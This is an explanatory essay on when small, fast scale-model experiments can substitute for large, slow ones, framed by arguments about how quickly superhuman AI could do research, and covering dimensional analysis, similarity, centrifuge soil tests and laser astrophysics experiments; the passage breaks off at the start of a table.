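# When small, fast experiments can stand in for large, slow ones

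## Why might small experiments remove the wait for large ones?

A scale model is a small physical copy of something large, such as a ship, a dam or an aircraft wing. Engineers test the copy to predict how the large thing will behave. They have worked this way for well over a century and, as Sterrett points out in *Scale Modeling*, they still do, although many philosophers of science assume that computers have made the method obsolete. The usual reasons for working small are cost and safety, since a model dam is cheap and its failure endangers no one. Working small can also save time, because many processes finish sooner in a small copy.

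Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) care mostly about how long experiments take. If AI systems come to think much faster than people, physical experiments will become the slow part of research, because faster thinking won't shorten them. Smaller experiments might also be faster.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made this argument in chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that introduced a wide public to nanotechnology, the building of devices at the scale of molecules. Drexler imagined AI engineers that design far faster than human ones, but acknowledged that testing their designs would still slow them down. He proposed making the test apparatus tiny. Molecular machines could build it in minutes, its parts could move a million times a second, and a million experiments could run side by side.

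Small experiments may be quick to build, fast to run and possible to run in many copies, but these are separate claims, and one can be false even if the others are true. For example, an apparatus that makes a million motions a second finishes an experiment of a billion motions in about 17 minutes, but if the apparatus takes a month to build, the result still takes a month.

All of this depended on what Drexler called replicating assemblers, which nobody had built. These molecular devices would build other devices, including copies of themselves. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition, Drexler (2006) dropped the self-copying as needlessly complex and proposed desktop-sized factories full of molecular machinery instead. He also reported that a US National Research Council committee had reviewed the idea that year and concluded that the speed and error rates of such machinery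 "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against building superhuman AI, still see large engineering challenges, though they expect a superhuman AI to need only a short testing phase. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, they give kinesin as an example of a fast molecular machine that already works. Kinesin is a protein that hauls cargo inside cells at up to 200 steps a second, while Drexler's figure of a million motions a second is 5,000 times faster. But kinesin is a soft protein working in water, so it is a poor guide to the stiff machinery he had in mind, and no one has tested his calculation.

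In the modern version of the argument, *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, a question-and-answer page about AI systems far more capable than any person, says that nanoscale experiments can be extremely fast because the distances are so short. A part that keeps its speed crosses a thousandth of the distance in a thousandth of the time. The weak point is the assumption that the part keeps its speed, which is true of only some small things.

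In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour spent in the shop. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the whole trip becomes only two and a half times faster because the hour in the shop remains. The car represents faster thinking, and the hour in the shop represents experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect fast thinkers to notice that experiments now take up most of the time and to look for ways to shorten them. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan after better methods and equipment let it map most of the genome in its last two years. The example is also some evidence against their view, since the project still took thirteen years.

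### Four ways to shorten research

Drexler and his successors mix together several ways of saving time. A researcher can make each run faster, do more runs at once, get by with fewer, or calculate the answer instead.

Only the quicker run depends on size itself, because a shorter distance takes less time to cross no matter how rich or clever the experimenter is. Running many copies in parallel depends on money and floor space. Small rigs help because each one costs less, but a rich enough laboratory could get the same effect by buying a thousand full-sized ones.

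Shrinking a water experiment cuts its cost much more than its duration. Heller (2011), in *Scale effects in physical hydraulic engineering models*, gives the rule of thumb that making a model n times smaller than the real thing divides the space a test needs by roughly n², its cost by n³, and its duration by only the square root of n. A model 25 times smaller would then take up 1/625 of the space and cost 1/15,625 as much, but the test would still last a fifth as long. The true saving is surely smaller, because wages and instrument costs do not shrink with the water tank. Even so, shrinking the experiment helps an engineer more by making room for extra copies than by speeding up each one.

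Extra copies run into a limit that money cannot lift. Some steps are serial: they cannot begin until the researcher knows the result of an earlier one. Suppose a project has s serial steps, each step means trying N candidates, one run lasts a time t, and the laboratory owns P identical rigs. The project then takes

s × (N/P) × t,

with N/P rounded up to a whole number. Take ten steps, a hundred candidates at each step and runs of one month. With one rig the project takes 1,000 months, or 83 years. With a hundred rigs it takes ten months. With a million rigs it also takes ten months, because 999,900 of them stand idle. Cut each run to a fifth of its length, and the ten months become two. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* attaches the same condition to parallel experiments: they help when choosing them does not require the results of a long chain of earlier ones.

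Experimenters can partly avoid the wait by guessing ahead and running every branch at once. If each step is a choice among ten options, a million rigs can try every combination of six such choices in a single round. This replaces six rounds with one, but only if the experimenter can list the options for the sixth step before seeing the result of the first. Builders sometimes do this on a small scale. According to the If Anyone Builds It supplement, the makers of GPS satellites provided for two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not, so they didn't have to settle which was right before launch.

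Good reasoning can reduce the number of runs needed. Yudkowsky and Soares note that space probes are so expensive to launch that engineers fit as many experiments as they can on each one and add general-purpose equipment that they can redirect from the ground. They also note that Einstein's general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers photographed the 1919 eclipse to test it on new data. They argue that a good enough reasoner could have accepted the theory on the old data. They may be right, but this works only when someone has already collected the data that contain the answer. Such data may not exist for how a new alloy wears over ten years.

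Calculation is the oldest alternative to the scale model. De Vries's Delft lecture notes, *Scale models in hydraulic engineering* (1982), recall that Lorentz calculated in 1926 how a dam across the Zuiderzee, then an inlet of the North Sea, would change the movement of the water. For a comparable problem in the south-west of the Netherlands in the late 1940s, engineers at the Delft Hydraulics Laboratory built a physical model. De Vries judged calculation the better tool for pressure surges in pipes, but thought the computers of 1982 too weak to calculate something like the forces on a tunnel section as tugboats lower it into place. Computers can now handle far more of these problems, but calculation still requires a fairly detailed mathematical description of the problem. For a physical model, such a description is desirable but not essential, because the water in the tank follows the laws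 of physics whether or not anyone has written them down. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* sets a similar limit, relying on simulation where the outcome doesn't depend on fine-grained physics that is unknown or would take too much computation.

### Prototype, model and the two ratios

The claim about size therefore depends on how long a process takes in a small copy compared with the original. Engineers have standard terms for this comparison. The prototype is the full-sized object or process being studied. The model is the physical copy used in the test, and it is usually smaller, though a model of something microscopic may be larger. The length ratio, n, is a length in the prototype divided by the corresponding length in the model. The time ratio is a process's duration in the prototype divided by its duration in the model.

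At Port Revel, a training centre for ships' captains and harbour pilots, trainees steer 1/25-scale models of large ships around a lake, so n is 25 and the time ratio is 5. In Sogreah's *Port Revel Shiphandling Course Manual* (2006), an hour on the real ship becomes twelve minutes on the model. The models move five times more slowly than real ships but have a twenty-fifth of the distance to cover, so they arrive in a fifth of the time. According to Port Revel's *All courses* page, 35 hours on the lake contain as many manoeuvres as 175 hours at sea. The trainees' nervous systems do not speed up to match, yet they have to react about five times as fast as on a real bridge. The same problem arises in any accelerated experiment in which a person or a slow instrument has to keep pace.

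Dimensionless groups explain why a model ship can show how a full-sized ship will move. A dimensionless group is a combination of measured quantities whose units cancel, so its value is the same in metres and seconds as in feet and hours. Many of these groups compare two forces. If a model has the same shape as its prototype and the forces that matter are in the same proportions, the model moves as the prototype does, only at a different size and pace.

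The best-known group is the Reynolds number, which compares inertia, the tendency of moving fluid to keep moving, with viscous friction. For a fluid of density ρ and viscosity μ that flows at speed V past an object of length L, the inertial force grows as ρL²V² and the viscous force as μVL. Dividing one by the other gives

Re = VL/ν,

where ν, the kinematic viscosity, is μ divided by ρ and comes to about one millionth of a square metre per second for water. An Olympic swimmer about two metres long, moving at two metres a second, has a Reynolds number of about 4 million. Inertia rules, and the swimmer glides between strokes. A bacterium two micrometres long, swimming at 30 micrometres a second, has a Reynolds number of about 0.00006, and it stops almost the instant it stops swimming.

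Because only the combined value matters, very different equipment can give the same answer. *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science* (Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly, 2011) compares two measurements of the friction between a flowing fluid and the wall of a pipe. A Princeton team used compressed air in a pipe 34 metres long that weighed about 25 tons. Donnelly's group in Oregon used several gases and liquid helium in a tube 28 centimetres long that weighed about an ounce. Where the Reynolds numbers of the two experiments overlapped, the results agreed to within about 2%.

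For ships, waves and anything else that gravity governs, the group that usually matters most is the Froude number, which compares inertia with gravity. Gravity pulls on the fluid with a force that grows as ρL³g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing the inertial force by this and taking the square root gives

Fr = V/√(gL).

Some authors leave out the square root, so a printed Froude number needs a second look before anyone compares it with another.

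Kram and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of reduced gravity on the preferred walk*, sped up a treadmill until nine volunteers preferred to run. The volunteers, whose legs averaged 0.89 metres in length, switched at 1.98 metres a second, a Froude number of 0.67 (0.45 in the squared form that the paper uses). The researchers then imitated weaker gravity by hanging the volunteers in a harness that pulled upwards with a nearly steady force. The volunteers switched at lower speeds as the simulated gravity fell, but down to four tenths of normal gravity they still switched at a Froude number between about 0.67 and 0.75. At one tenth of normal gravity the number rose to slightly above 1, so the rule that people switch at roughly the same Froude number failed. The researchers attribute this to the swinging limbs, which also press the body towards the ground. The Froude number leaves out that force,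 which hardly matters at normal gravity but matters a good deal once gravity is nearly gone.

A small experiment can stand in for a large one only if it gives the right answer about the prototype and gives it sooner. To give the right answer, it must keep the important forces in the same proportions as in the prototype. De Vries calls modelling a detour because the engineer turns the prototype's problem into a problem for the model, solves it there, and translates the solution back. The time this takes includes building the model and checking its results against measurements on the prototype or, if the prototype does not exist yet, on similar structures. Accuracy and speed also conflict, because a smaller model usually runs faster but, as Heller warns, tends to behave less like the prototype.

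## When does a small model follow the same law as the full-sized thing?

To keep the forces in proportion, an engineer has to know which ratios to match, and the standard tool for finding them is the Buckingham pi theorem. The engineer lists every quantity that affects the result, and the theorem gives the number of independent dimensionless groups that can be formed from the quantities involved. If a model and its prototype agree in every group except the one containing the unknown result, they must agree in that one too, so the engineer can calculate the prototype's result from the model's.

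### The pi theorem

Suppose that q quantities obey a law

G(Q₁, Q₂, …) = 0.

Each quantity has dimensions, which are the powers of mass, length, time and so on in its unit. Speed, for instance, is length to the power 1 times time to the power −1. Write the powers for each quantity in a column, put the columns side by side, and the result is the dimensional matrix. Its rank, k, is the largest number of columns of which none is a combination of the others. If the law holds in every consistent system of units, it reduces to

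Φ(Π₁, Π₂, …) = 0,

with only q − k arguments, each a dimensionless product of powers of the original quantities.

A law of nature cannot depend on whether people measure in metres or feet, so a physicist may use any units, and can always choose them so that k of the q quantities equal 1. Only the other q − k numbers can then vary, so the law must be a relation among them. Expressed in ordinary units, these numbers are the dimensionless groups.

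Lord Rayleigh proposed a "method of dimensions" in 1877, and MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the pi theorem list versions by Vaschy in 1892 and Riabouchinsky in 1911. The credit went to Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, who published his version in 1914 and wrote the dimensionless groups with the Greek capital pi. Physicists and engineers still rely on the theorem. Charles Clark, of the bureau's successor, counted 131 papers from 2019 that cited Buckingham.

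Units are human conventions, so it is odd that they can reveal how a large thing behaves compared with a small one. In *Why dimensional analysis works*, Maruoka (2026) explains this by looking at the numbers in a measurement. Rewriting 3 metres as 300 centimetres changes the 3 to 300, although nothing has physically changed. Stretching a 3-metre object to 300 metres changes the number in the same way. A formula that holds under every change of units therefore also holds under any real change of size that alters the numbers in the same pattern. Maruoka regards this match between changes of units and changes of size as in a sense accidental, and thinks that most problems also have regularities that units cannot reveal.

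### Drag on a sphere

Take a smooth sphere in a steady stream of fluid. The quantities are the drag force F, the speed V, the diameter D, and the fluid's density ρ and viscosity μ. Their dimensional matrix is:

| | F | V | D | ρ | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Length | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Time | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The columns for V, D and ρ are independent, and three rows cannot have more than three independent columns, so k is 3. With five quantities, there are 5 − 3 = 2 groups.

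To find the first, multiply F by unknown powers of the three independent quantities, F ρᵃ Vᵇ Dᶜ, and require every dimension to cancel:

- mass: 1 + a = 0, so a = −1
- time: −2 − b = 0, so b = −2
- length: 1 − 3a + b + c = 0, so c = −2

The group is F/(ρV²D²). The same steps with μ in place of F give μ/(ρVD), which is the Reynolds number, Re, turned upside down. The law of drag must therefore have the form

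F/(ρV²D²) = Φ(Re).

The algebra doesn't give the curve Φ, so someone has to measure it, but one small sphere is enough. Suppose an engineer wants the drag on a moored balloon 1.5 metres across in a wind of one metre a second. Air has a kinematic viscosity of about 15 millionths of a square metre per second, so the Reynolds number is 100,000. A ball 10 centimetres across in water moving at one metre a second has the same Reynolds number. If the drag on the ball is 1.8 newtons, its drag group is 1.8/(1,000 × 1² × 0.1²), or 0.18. The balloon's drag group must also be 0.18, so in air with a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre its drag is 0.18 × 1.2 × 1² × 1.5², or about 0.49 newtons.

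The engineer can trace the curve for every smooth sphere in every ordinary fluid, within the range of Reynolds numbers tested, by varying only the water's speed. Testing every combination of ten values each of speed, diameter, density and viscosity would take 10,000 runs, but the theorem lets the engineer cover ten Reynolds numbers with ten runs.

### Similarity of shape, motion and force

Engineers distinguish three kinds of similarity. Geometric similarity means that every length in the prototype is n times the corresponding length in the model. Here n is 15, so the diameter and the bumps on the surface must be 15 times smaller in the model. The distance to the nearest wall must also be 15 times smaller if the wall is close enough to disturb the flow.

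Kinematic similarity means that the velocities at corresponding points around the ball and the balloon point the same way and differ in size by a fixed ratio, so the streamlines have the same shape. Dynamic similarity means that the forces at corresponding points also have a fixed ratio. If inertia is a thousand times greater than friction at some point behind the balloon, the same is true at the corresponding point behind the ball. For the smooth sphere, geometric similarity and an equal Reynolds number ensure both kinematic and dynamic similarity.

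In practice a test often matches some groups and misses others. In classical theory, such a test is simply dissimilar, which is little help in deciding whether to trust it. Yuan and Lozano-Durán (2025), in *Dimensionless learning based on information*, propose scoring the degree of similarity from 0 to 1. The score is 1 − e^(−I), where I is the mutual information between the matched groups and the result, a measure of how much knowing the groups reduces uncertainty about the result. The score is 0 when the groups have no bearing on the result and 1 when they determine it exactly. Estimating I requires data in which both the groups and the result vary, and an engineer testing a new design on a small model may have none.

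### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem cannot supply a variable that the engineer forgot. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on dimensional analysis describe the starting point as a list of the variables that someone thinks are important, and the result depends on that list being complete. If a variable is missing, the algebra still works, but it gives a simpler law that omits that variable.

Leave viscosity off the list for the sphere. Four quantities and a rank of 3 leave a single group, which has nothing to depend on and must be a constant:

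F = C ρV²D².

The engineer measures C once, in the water test, and gets 0.18. For a bead sinking through syrup at a Reynolds number of 0.01, the formula then predicts a drag about 5,000 times too small. The true drag in such slow flow is 3πμVD (Stokes's law), which makes the drag group 3π/Re, or about 940. Leaving out density instead of viscosity gives F = C μVD, which looks just as plausible on paper. It is exactly right for the bead but about 2,000 times too small at the balloon's Reynolds number.

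A pipe's friction factor, f, compares the drag of its wall with the inertia of the fluid. Sanfins, Ramos and Naiff (2024) explain in *Similarity Learning with neural networks* that f depends only on the Reynolds number in a smooth pipe, but lining the pipe with sand grains of size r adds a second dimensionless group, r/D, the ratio of grain size to pipe diameter. In very rough pipes, f grows as the cube root of r/D. Suppose an engineer builds a model of such a pipe at an eighth of the width but forgets to scale the roughness and uses the same sand. Then r/D is eight times larger in the model, so its friction factor is twice the prototype's even when the Reynolds numbers match.

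The engineer might not notice a forgotten variable, because it shows up as scatter around the curve only if it varied during the tests, and every test on this model used the same grains. Even when the scatter does appear, better fitting won't remove it. Yuan and Lozano-Durán prove that any formula or AI system has a minimum error set by how much information its inputs carry about the result. The list of variables for the sphere is incomplete too. Near the speed of sound, the drag depends on the ratio of the sphere's speed to that of sound, and other forces become important only at very small sizes.

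The groups can also be chosen in more than one way. Multiplying the drag group by Re² gives ρF/μ², which does not contain the speed and so is handier for finding the speed from a known force. Any such combination is as valid as the original. Maruoka replotted measurements of a ball striking a soft board using groups with exponents as extreme as 50 and −100, and the points still fell on a single curve.

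The theorem gives the largest number of groups a problem could need, but it does not rank them, and some may hardly matter. In one application, Yuan and Lozano-Durán started with seven groups and found that two carried the useful information.

Finally, the curve may bend sharply outside the tested range. The drag group of a smooth sphere hardly changes over a wide range of Reynolds numbers, then drops by more than half around 300,000, when the thin layer of fluid next to the surface becomes turbulent. A wind of four metres a second takes the balloon past that point. An engineer who had stopped testing at 100,000 and extended the flat part of the curve would overestimate the drag by more than a factor of two.

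### Complete and incomplete similarity

Some groups stop mattering once they are large or small enough. A model then need not match them, which makes it much easier to build. The applied mathematician Grigory Barenblatt set out two ways in which this can happen. Take a result that depends on two groups,

Π = Φ(Π₁, Π₂),

and let Π₂ become very large or very small. In complete similarity, Φ settles down to a finite limit other than zero, and Π₂ drops out:

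Π ≈ Φ₀(Π₁).

The sphere comes close to complete similarity between Reynolds numbers of roughly 1,000 and 200,000, where the drag group is nearly constant. In that range, an engineer who leaves out viscosity makes little error. Sanfins and colleagues warn that complete similarity is far from the most common case.

In incomplete similarity, Φ has no such limit, however extreme Π₂ becomes. The two groups merge into one, and the result needs rescaling by a power of Π₂:

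Π ≈ Π₂ᵃ Φ₁(Π₁Π₂ᵇ).

The exponents a and b have to come from experiment or from a theory of the particular process. Dimensional analysis cannot determine them, because every power of the dimensionless Π₂ is also dimensionless.

Rough pipes are the best-known example. In 1932 and 1933 Johann Nikuradse measured the friction in pipes lined with sand grains of known size. The results formed a family of curves, one for each value of r/D. In 2006, as Sanfins and colleagues recount, Nigel Goldenfeld brought them onto a single curve with

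f = Re^(−1/4) Φ₁(Re^(3/4) r/D).

The exponent 1/4 comes from experiments that Blasius reported in 1911, in which the friction factor of smooth pipes fell as Re^(−1/4). The 3/4 follows from the cube-root law for very rough pipes, where the friction factor no longer depends on the Reynolds number. The law requires Φ₁ to grow as the cube root of its argument, and Re^(−1/4) × (Reᵇ)^(1/3) is independent of Re only if b is 3/4.

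A model pipe 1/16 as wide as the prototype, carrying the same water at the same speed, has a Reynolds number 16 times too low, so ordinary matching fails. But if its sand grains are half the size of the prototype's, the ratio of grain size to pipe diameter, r/D, is eight times larger. Since 16^(3/4) is also 8, the merged group, Re^(3/4)(r/D), is unchanged. The model's friction factor is then twice the prototype's, because 16^(1/4) is 2, and the engineer can halve it to get the prototype's value. This works only while both pipes stay within the turbulent conditions that Nikuradse's curve covers.

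Exponents can also change from one material to another. Maruoka discusses a mound of groundwater that spreads through cracked, porous rock while the rock soaks up some of the water. The mound's original width continues to affect its height no matter how much time passes, and the exponents depend on a dimensionless property of the rock, c. Maruoka's formula implies that the height at the centre falls with time t as t^(−1/(3 − 2c)). If c is zero, the mound takes 1,000 times as long to fall to a tenth of a given height as it took to reach that height. If c is a half, it takes 100 times as long. A tank filled with rock that has a different c from the prototype's would therefore give the wrong rule for converting its times to the prototype's, and the experimenter could not detect the error by checking the units.

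Maruoka sorts problems into three types on this basis. In the first, such as a dye diffusing along a line, analyzing the units reveals every regularity. The second type, such as the ball striking the soft board, has an additional scaling with fixed exponents. Analyzing the units reduces the ball problem's seven quantities to four groups, and merging those into two requires a theory of the board's springiness and friction. In the third type, which includes the groundwater problem, the exponents vary. Maruoka's claim that analyzing the units is not enough in most problems is an impression rather than a count, but it is consistent with the warning from Sanfins and colleagues.

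### Letting software find the groups

Choosing the right groups has traditionally taken an expert. Cheng, Zhang and He (2026), in *AI Buckingham*, describe a system that automates much of the work. The user supplies a plain-language description of the problem, the quantities to consider and a table of data. An AI language model works out the dimensions of each quantity, checks them against a reference collection and picks one of several ready-made procedures. Conventional software then does the numerical work:

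1. It builds the possible groups from the dimensional matrix.
2. Where the procedure calls for it, it fits a smooth surface to the data and looks for separate regimes, meaning regions where the result responds to different groups.
3. Within each regime it searches for the group that shares the most mutual information with the result, and adds another only if that helps by more than a set amount.
4. It drops quantities whose exponents are close to zero and rounds the rest to simple fractions where little information is lost.
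5. It fits a curve to 80% of the data and checks it on the other 20%.

Cheng and colleagues tried the system on ten problems.

| Problem | Type | Data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conducting fluid in a magnetic generator | Complete | 483 simulated flows | A pressure group with no magnetic term |
| Wall friction under changing pressure | Complete | 144 measured and simulated flows | One group combining several Reynolds numbers |
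| Heat rising between two plates | Complete | 182 measurements | The known Rayleigh number |
| Laser melting of metal powder | Complete | 90 X-ray measurements | The known keyhole number |
| Smooth flow along a flat plate | Complete | 200 points computed from theory | The known Blasius variable |
| Drag of rough surfaces | Complete | 104 surfaces | Two new groups |
| Fast gas flow along a wall | Incomplete | About 1,100 simulated points | A correction for density and viscosity |
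| Rough pipes | Incomplete | 414 of Nikuradse's measurements | Goldenfeld's merged group |
| Turbulent mixing across a channel | Several regimes | 1,000 points computed from a formula | Three zones, each with its own group |
| Flow in a rough pipe, smooth or turbulent | Several regimes | 1,200 points computed from formulas | Two regimes, each with its own group |

The rough-pipe result is the most convincing recovery, because the data are real measurements and units alone can't determine the exponents. Before rounding, the system's exponents were equivalent to 0.24 and 0.74, compared with Goldenfeld's 0.25 and 0.75. The flat plate, the channel and the last pipe problem are weaker evidence, because their data came from the same formulas whose structure the system then found. In the last pipe problem, Cheng and colleagues switched between two formulas at a Reynolds number of 3,000, and the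 system put its boundary close to that value.

The result for rough surfaces is new. Engineers describe a rough surface by the size of uniform sand grains that would cause the same friction, and they want to predict that size from the surface's shape without a flow test. Cheng and colleagues gave the system seven common statistics, such as average height, slope and porosity. The pi theorem reduces these to six groups, and the system condensed those into two. On 21 surfaces held back from the fitting, predictions from the two groups were off by 18.75% on average, compared with 26.74% for predictions from the seven raw statistics. The improvement is useful, but 21 surfaces is a small test. The groups also contain powers, such as slope to the 0.12, that come from fitting, not theory, so there is little reason to trust them on surfaces unlike the 104 in the collection.

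The AI part of the system, run with a small OpenAI model called GPT-5 mini, identified the quantities and their dimensions correctly in 197 of 200 trials after one round of checking. The system is limited by how much data it needs. By default it accepts a separate regime only if at least 60 data points fall within it, so it could not have split the 104 rough surfaces into two regimes even if two existed. It searches only products of powers, so it misses any law that depends on a sum. It also works from the quantities that the user names, so the problem of the forgotten variable remains.

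The magnetic generator shows that a simplified law may not hold outside the range of the data behind it. The system found exponents of 0.005 for the magnetic field and 0.003 for the fluid's electrical resistance, and removed both variables from the law. Cheng and colleagues claim only that magnetism hardly affected the flow "over the sampled parameter range". In a strong enough field, the magnetic force does slow the fluid. An engineer who used the simplified law to design a small test of a more powerful generator would therefore leave out a force essential to generating power.

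## Does a smaller experiment run faster?

A model can obey the same law as its prototype and still run no faster. How long a process takes depends on the quantities that govern it, which an engineer can combine into a characteristic time. If the model and prototype are similar, the process lasts the same number of characteristic times in both, so the ratio of the prototype's duration to the model's equals the ratio of their characteristic times.

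### Four time ratios

Where gravity drives the motion, as with waves, ships and water going over a dam, the characteristic time is √(L/g), where L is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing the length by n therefore divides the time by √n, as it does for Port Revel's ships.

Making a solid n times smaller has a larger effect on elastic waves, cutting the time they take to cross it by a factor of n. A push travels through the solid at the speed of sound, c = √(E/ρ), where E is the material's stiffness and ρ its density. Neither depends on the size of the piece, so the crossing time, L/c, is proportional to its length, L. Vibrations follow the same rule because they are waves running back and forth. A one-metre steel bar struck on its end rings at about 2,500 cycles a second, and a one-centimetre bar at about 250,000.

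Diffusion speeds up the most when an experiment shrinks. A dissolved molecule wanders at random and needs four times as long to get twice as far, so the characteristic time is L²/D, where L is the distance and D measures how readily the substance spreads. Heat moves through a solid by the same law, taking roughly three years to cross ten metres of concrete but under three hours to cross ten centimetres.

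Shrinking an experiment does not speed up a chemical reaction, because the reaction's rate depends on temperature and concentration, not on size. *Explosive Nucleosynthesis* (Arnett, 1999) contrasts diffusion with reactions in stars. The time for heat or particles to diffuse out of a sphere grows as the square of its radius, while the time for two particles to react depends on density, speed and the likelihood of a reaction. A smaller experiment also doesn't speed up cell division or creep, the slow stretching or sagging of a material under a steady load.

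| What sets the pace | Characteristic time | Time ratio | Time ratio for n = 100 | A prototype year lasts, in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity-driven flow | √(L/g) | √n | 10 | 37 days |
| Elastic waves and vibration | L/c | n | 100 | 3.7 days |
| Diffusion and heat conduction | L²/D | n² | 10,000 | 53 minutes |
| Reactions, creep, cell division | Contains no length | 1 | 1 | 1 year |

These ratios assume that model and prototype share the same materials, temperature and gravity. They also assume that a single process controls the speed, which is often false. Fresh concrete gives off heat for weeks as it hardens. In a large dam the heat cannot escape that quickly, so the core grows hot and may crack when it cools. In a 1/100 model the heat escapes within hours but the hardening still takes weeks, so the model stays cool and does not reveal the risk of cracking.

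### Soil in a centrifuge

A clay layer under a new embankment can settle for decades as the weight squeezes water out of it. A thin layer of the same clay on a laboratory bench would drain quickly, but it would be a poor guide to how the full layer behaves, because soil becomes stiffer and stronger under pressure and a thin layer has hardly any weight pressing on it.

Engineers supply the missing weight by whirling the model at the end of a rotating arm. The vertical stress at a depth z in soil of density ρ is ρgz. In a 1/n model the corresponding depth is z/n, and if the centrifuge produces n times normal gravity, the stress there is

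ρ × (ng) × (z/n) = ρgz,

the same as in the prototype. Western University's *Theory Behind Geotechnical Centrifuge Modelling* calls this equality the central basis of the method. Ten centimetres of clay at 100 times gravity (100 g) has the stresses of a ten-metre layer, about two atmospheres at the bottom. On the bench the figure would be a fiftieth of an atmosphere.

Because the soil and its stresses are the same, the pressure of the trapped water diffuses by the same law but over a distance n times shorter, so the layer drains n² times faster. Water that seeps downwards under its own weight also completes its path n² times sooner, because it moves n times faster and the path is n times shorter.

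At n = 100, one day in the centrifuge represents 10,000 days of drainage, or about 27 years. Leclerc (2026, *À 15 mètres sous terre, la Chine a mis en place*) reports that a Chinese centrifuge can simulate a century of soil pollution in 3.65 days, exactly as the n² rule predicts at 100 g. The claim holds for the pollutant's movement but not for its chemistry. If bacteria in the soil break down half of a pollutant every ten years, less than a thousandth of it remains after a century. After 3.65 days in the centrifuge, nearly all of it remains, so the test would greatly exaggerate how much reaches the groundwater.

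Higher gravity saves more time, but the centrifuge can then carry less soil. The Chinese machines belong to Zhejiang University's CHIEF facility in Hangzhou. According to eHangzhou's *China debuts world's mightiest centrifuge, unleashing ultra-intense gravity* (2025), the CHIEF1300 can generate 300 g for a load of up to 20 tonnes, but it presumably can't reach both limits at once. IBTimes UK's *China's CHIEF1900 Might Warp Space-Time* gives the CHIEF1300's capacity as 1,300 g-tonnes (the load in tonnes multiplied by the number of g). At 300 g, a day would stand for 246 years of drainage, but the machine could carry only a little over four tonnes. The newer CHIEF1900, with a capacity of 1,900 g-tonnes, could carry 19 tonnes at 100 g.

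To keep an earthquake's force in proportion to the soil's weight, the model's acceleration must also be n times larger, while its movements are n times smaller. Acceleration is distance divided by time squared, so the shaking must happen n times faster. Creep happens at its normal speed because neither the stress nor the temperature has changed. One hour at 100 g therefore represents 100 hours of shaking, 14 months of drainage and one hour of creep.

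### When two processes act together

The mismatch matters most for earthquakes in wet sand. Shaking packs the grains closer together and raises the pressure of the water between them. If the pressure rises far enough, the water carries the weight the grains used to carry, and the ground flows like a liquid, which engineers call liquefaction.

Suppose the ground shakes for 20 seconds and the water would need 2,000 seconds to drain. In a 1/100 model at 100 g, the shaking and the drainage each take 0.2 seconds. Much of the water escapes during the shaking, so the pressure doesn't build up as it should and the model makes the ground look safer than it is.

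The usual remedy is to replace the water with a liquid n times more viscous, which drains n times more slowly, so that drainage and shaking speed up by the same factor. Ghazy, Abdoun and El-Sekelly tested this in *Centrifuge Modeling of Silty Sand Liquefaction under Double Drainage Conditions* (2026) by modelling the same five-metre layer of silty sand at 20 g and again at 45 g. They used liquids about 20 and 45 times as viscous as water and gave both models the equivalent of the same earthquake, which shook twice a second.

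If the scaling rules are right, the two models' results should agree after conversion to prototype size and time, and they very nearly did. Halfway down the layer, the excess water pressure peaked at 42% of the load on the grains in one test and 41% in the other. Near the top, the figures were 76% and 67%. Ghazy and colleagues attribute this larger gap to the position of a sensor, though the 20 g model also shook slightly harder. After the shaking stopped, the pressure fell along almost the same curve in both. This is good evidence that the thick liquid works as intended between 20 g and 45 g. It is weaker evidence about real ground, because comparing the two models would not reveal an error common to both.

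Using a thicker liquid gives up most of the time saved on drainage. With a liquid 100 times thicker than water, a day at 100 g represents 100 days of drainage instead of 27 years. This method would be useless for clay that creeps while it drains. Slowing drainage enough to match the creep would require a liquid 10,000 times thicker than water, and the test would then take as long as the full-scale process.

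Soil grains cause a further problem, because the engineer usually has to use the same soil in the model. A pile one metre wide in sand with half-millimetre grains is 2,000 grains across. At 1/100 scale it is only 20 grains across, and the sand no longer acts on it as a smooth mass. Western University warns of this for foundations, piles and retaining walls, and says the container's walls can also distort results. Garnier, in *Catalogue of scaling laws and similitude questions in geotechnical centrifuge modelling*, proposed in 2002 to keep an inventory of settled and open questions.

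### Supernovae in the laboratory

Physicists have extended the method much further with lasers, which can briefly heat and compress a speck of matter until it behaves like part of an exploding star. S&TR (2000), the magazine of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, traces the work to 1995, when Livermore physicist Bruce Remington noticed two similar pictures in different journals. One showed a simulated fusion capsule less than a tenth of a millimetre across, and the other showed a simulated supernova spanning millions of kilometres.

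In the supernova SN 1987A, heavy elements from the core reached the surface sooner than a smooth, spherical explosion would allow. The likely cause was the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, in which fingers of dense fluid push into a lighter fluid. But simulations of this mixing did not match the observations. Either they calculated the mixing wrongly or some other process was involved, and a laboratory test could help decide which.

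Dmitri Ryutov, Remington and colleagues worked out in 1999 when such a test is valid. Remington, Drake and Ryutov (2005), in *Experimental astrophysics with high power lasers and Z pinches*, apply the conditions to the boundary between the star's helium and hydrogen:

- The matter must behave as a fluid in both the star and the target.
- Viscosity and heat conduction must be negligible in both, which means that the Reynolds number and its counterpart for heat, the Péclet number, must be large.
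- Pressure must respond to compression in a similar way.
- Density and pressure must start with profiles of the same shape.
- Any simplification of the geometry must be harmless for as long as the test lasts.

The flow then obeys Euler's equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Multiply every length by a, every density by b and every pressure by c, and the equations stay the same as long as every time is multiplied by

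a√(b/c).

The square root appears because √(pressure/density) is a speed, and time is length divided by speed. *A Review of Astrophysics Experiments on Intense Lasers* (Remington, Arnett and colleagues, 1999) gives the values for the star and the target.

| | Supernova | Laser target | Ratio |
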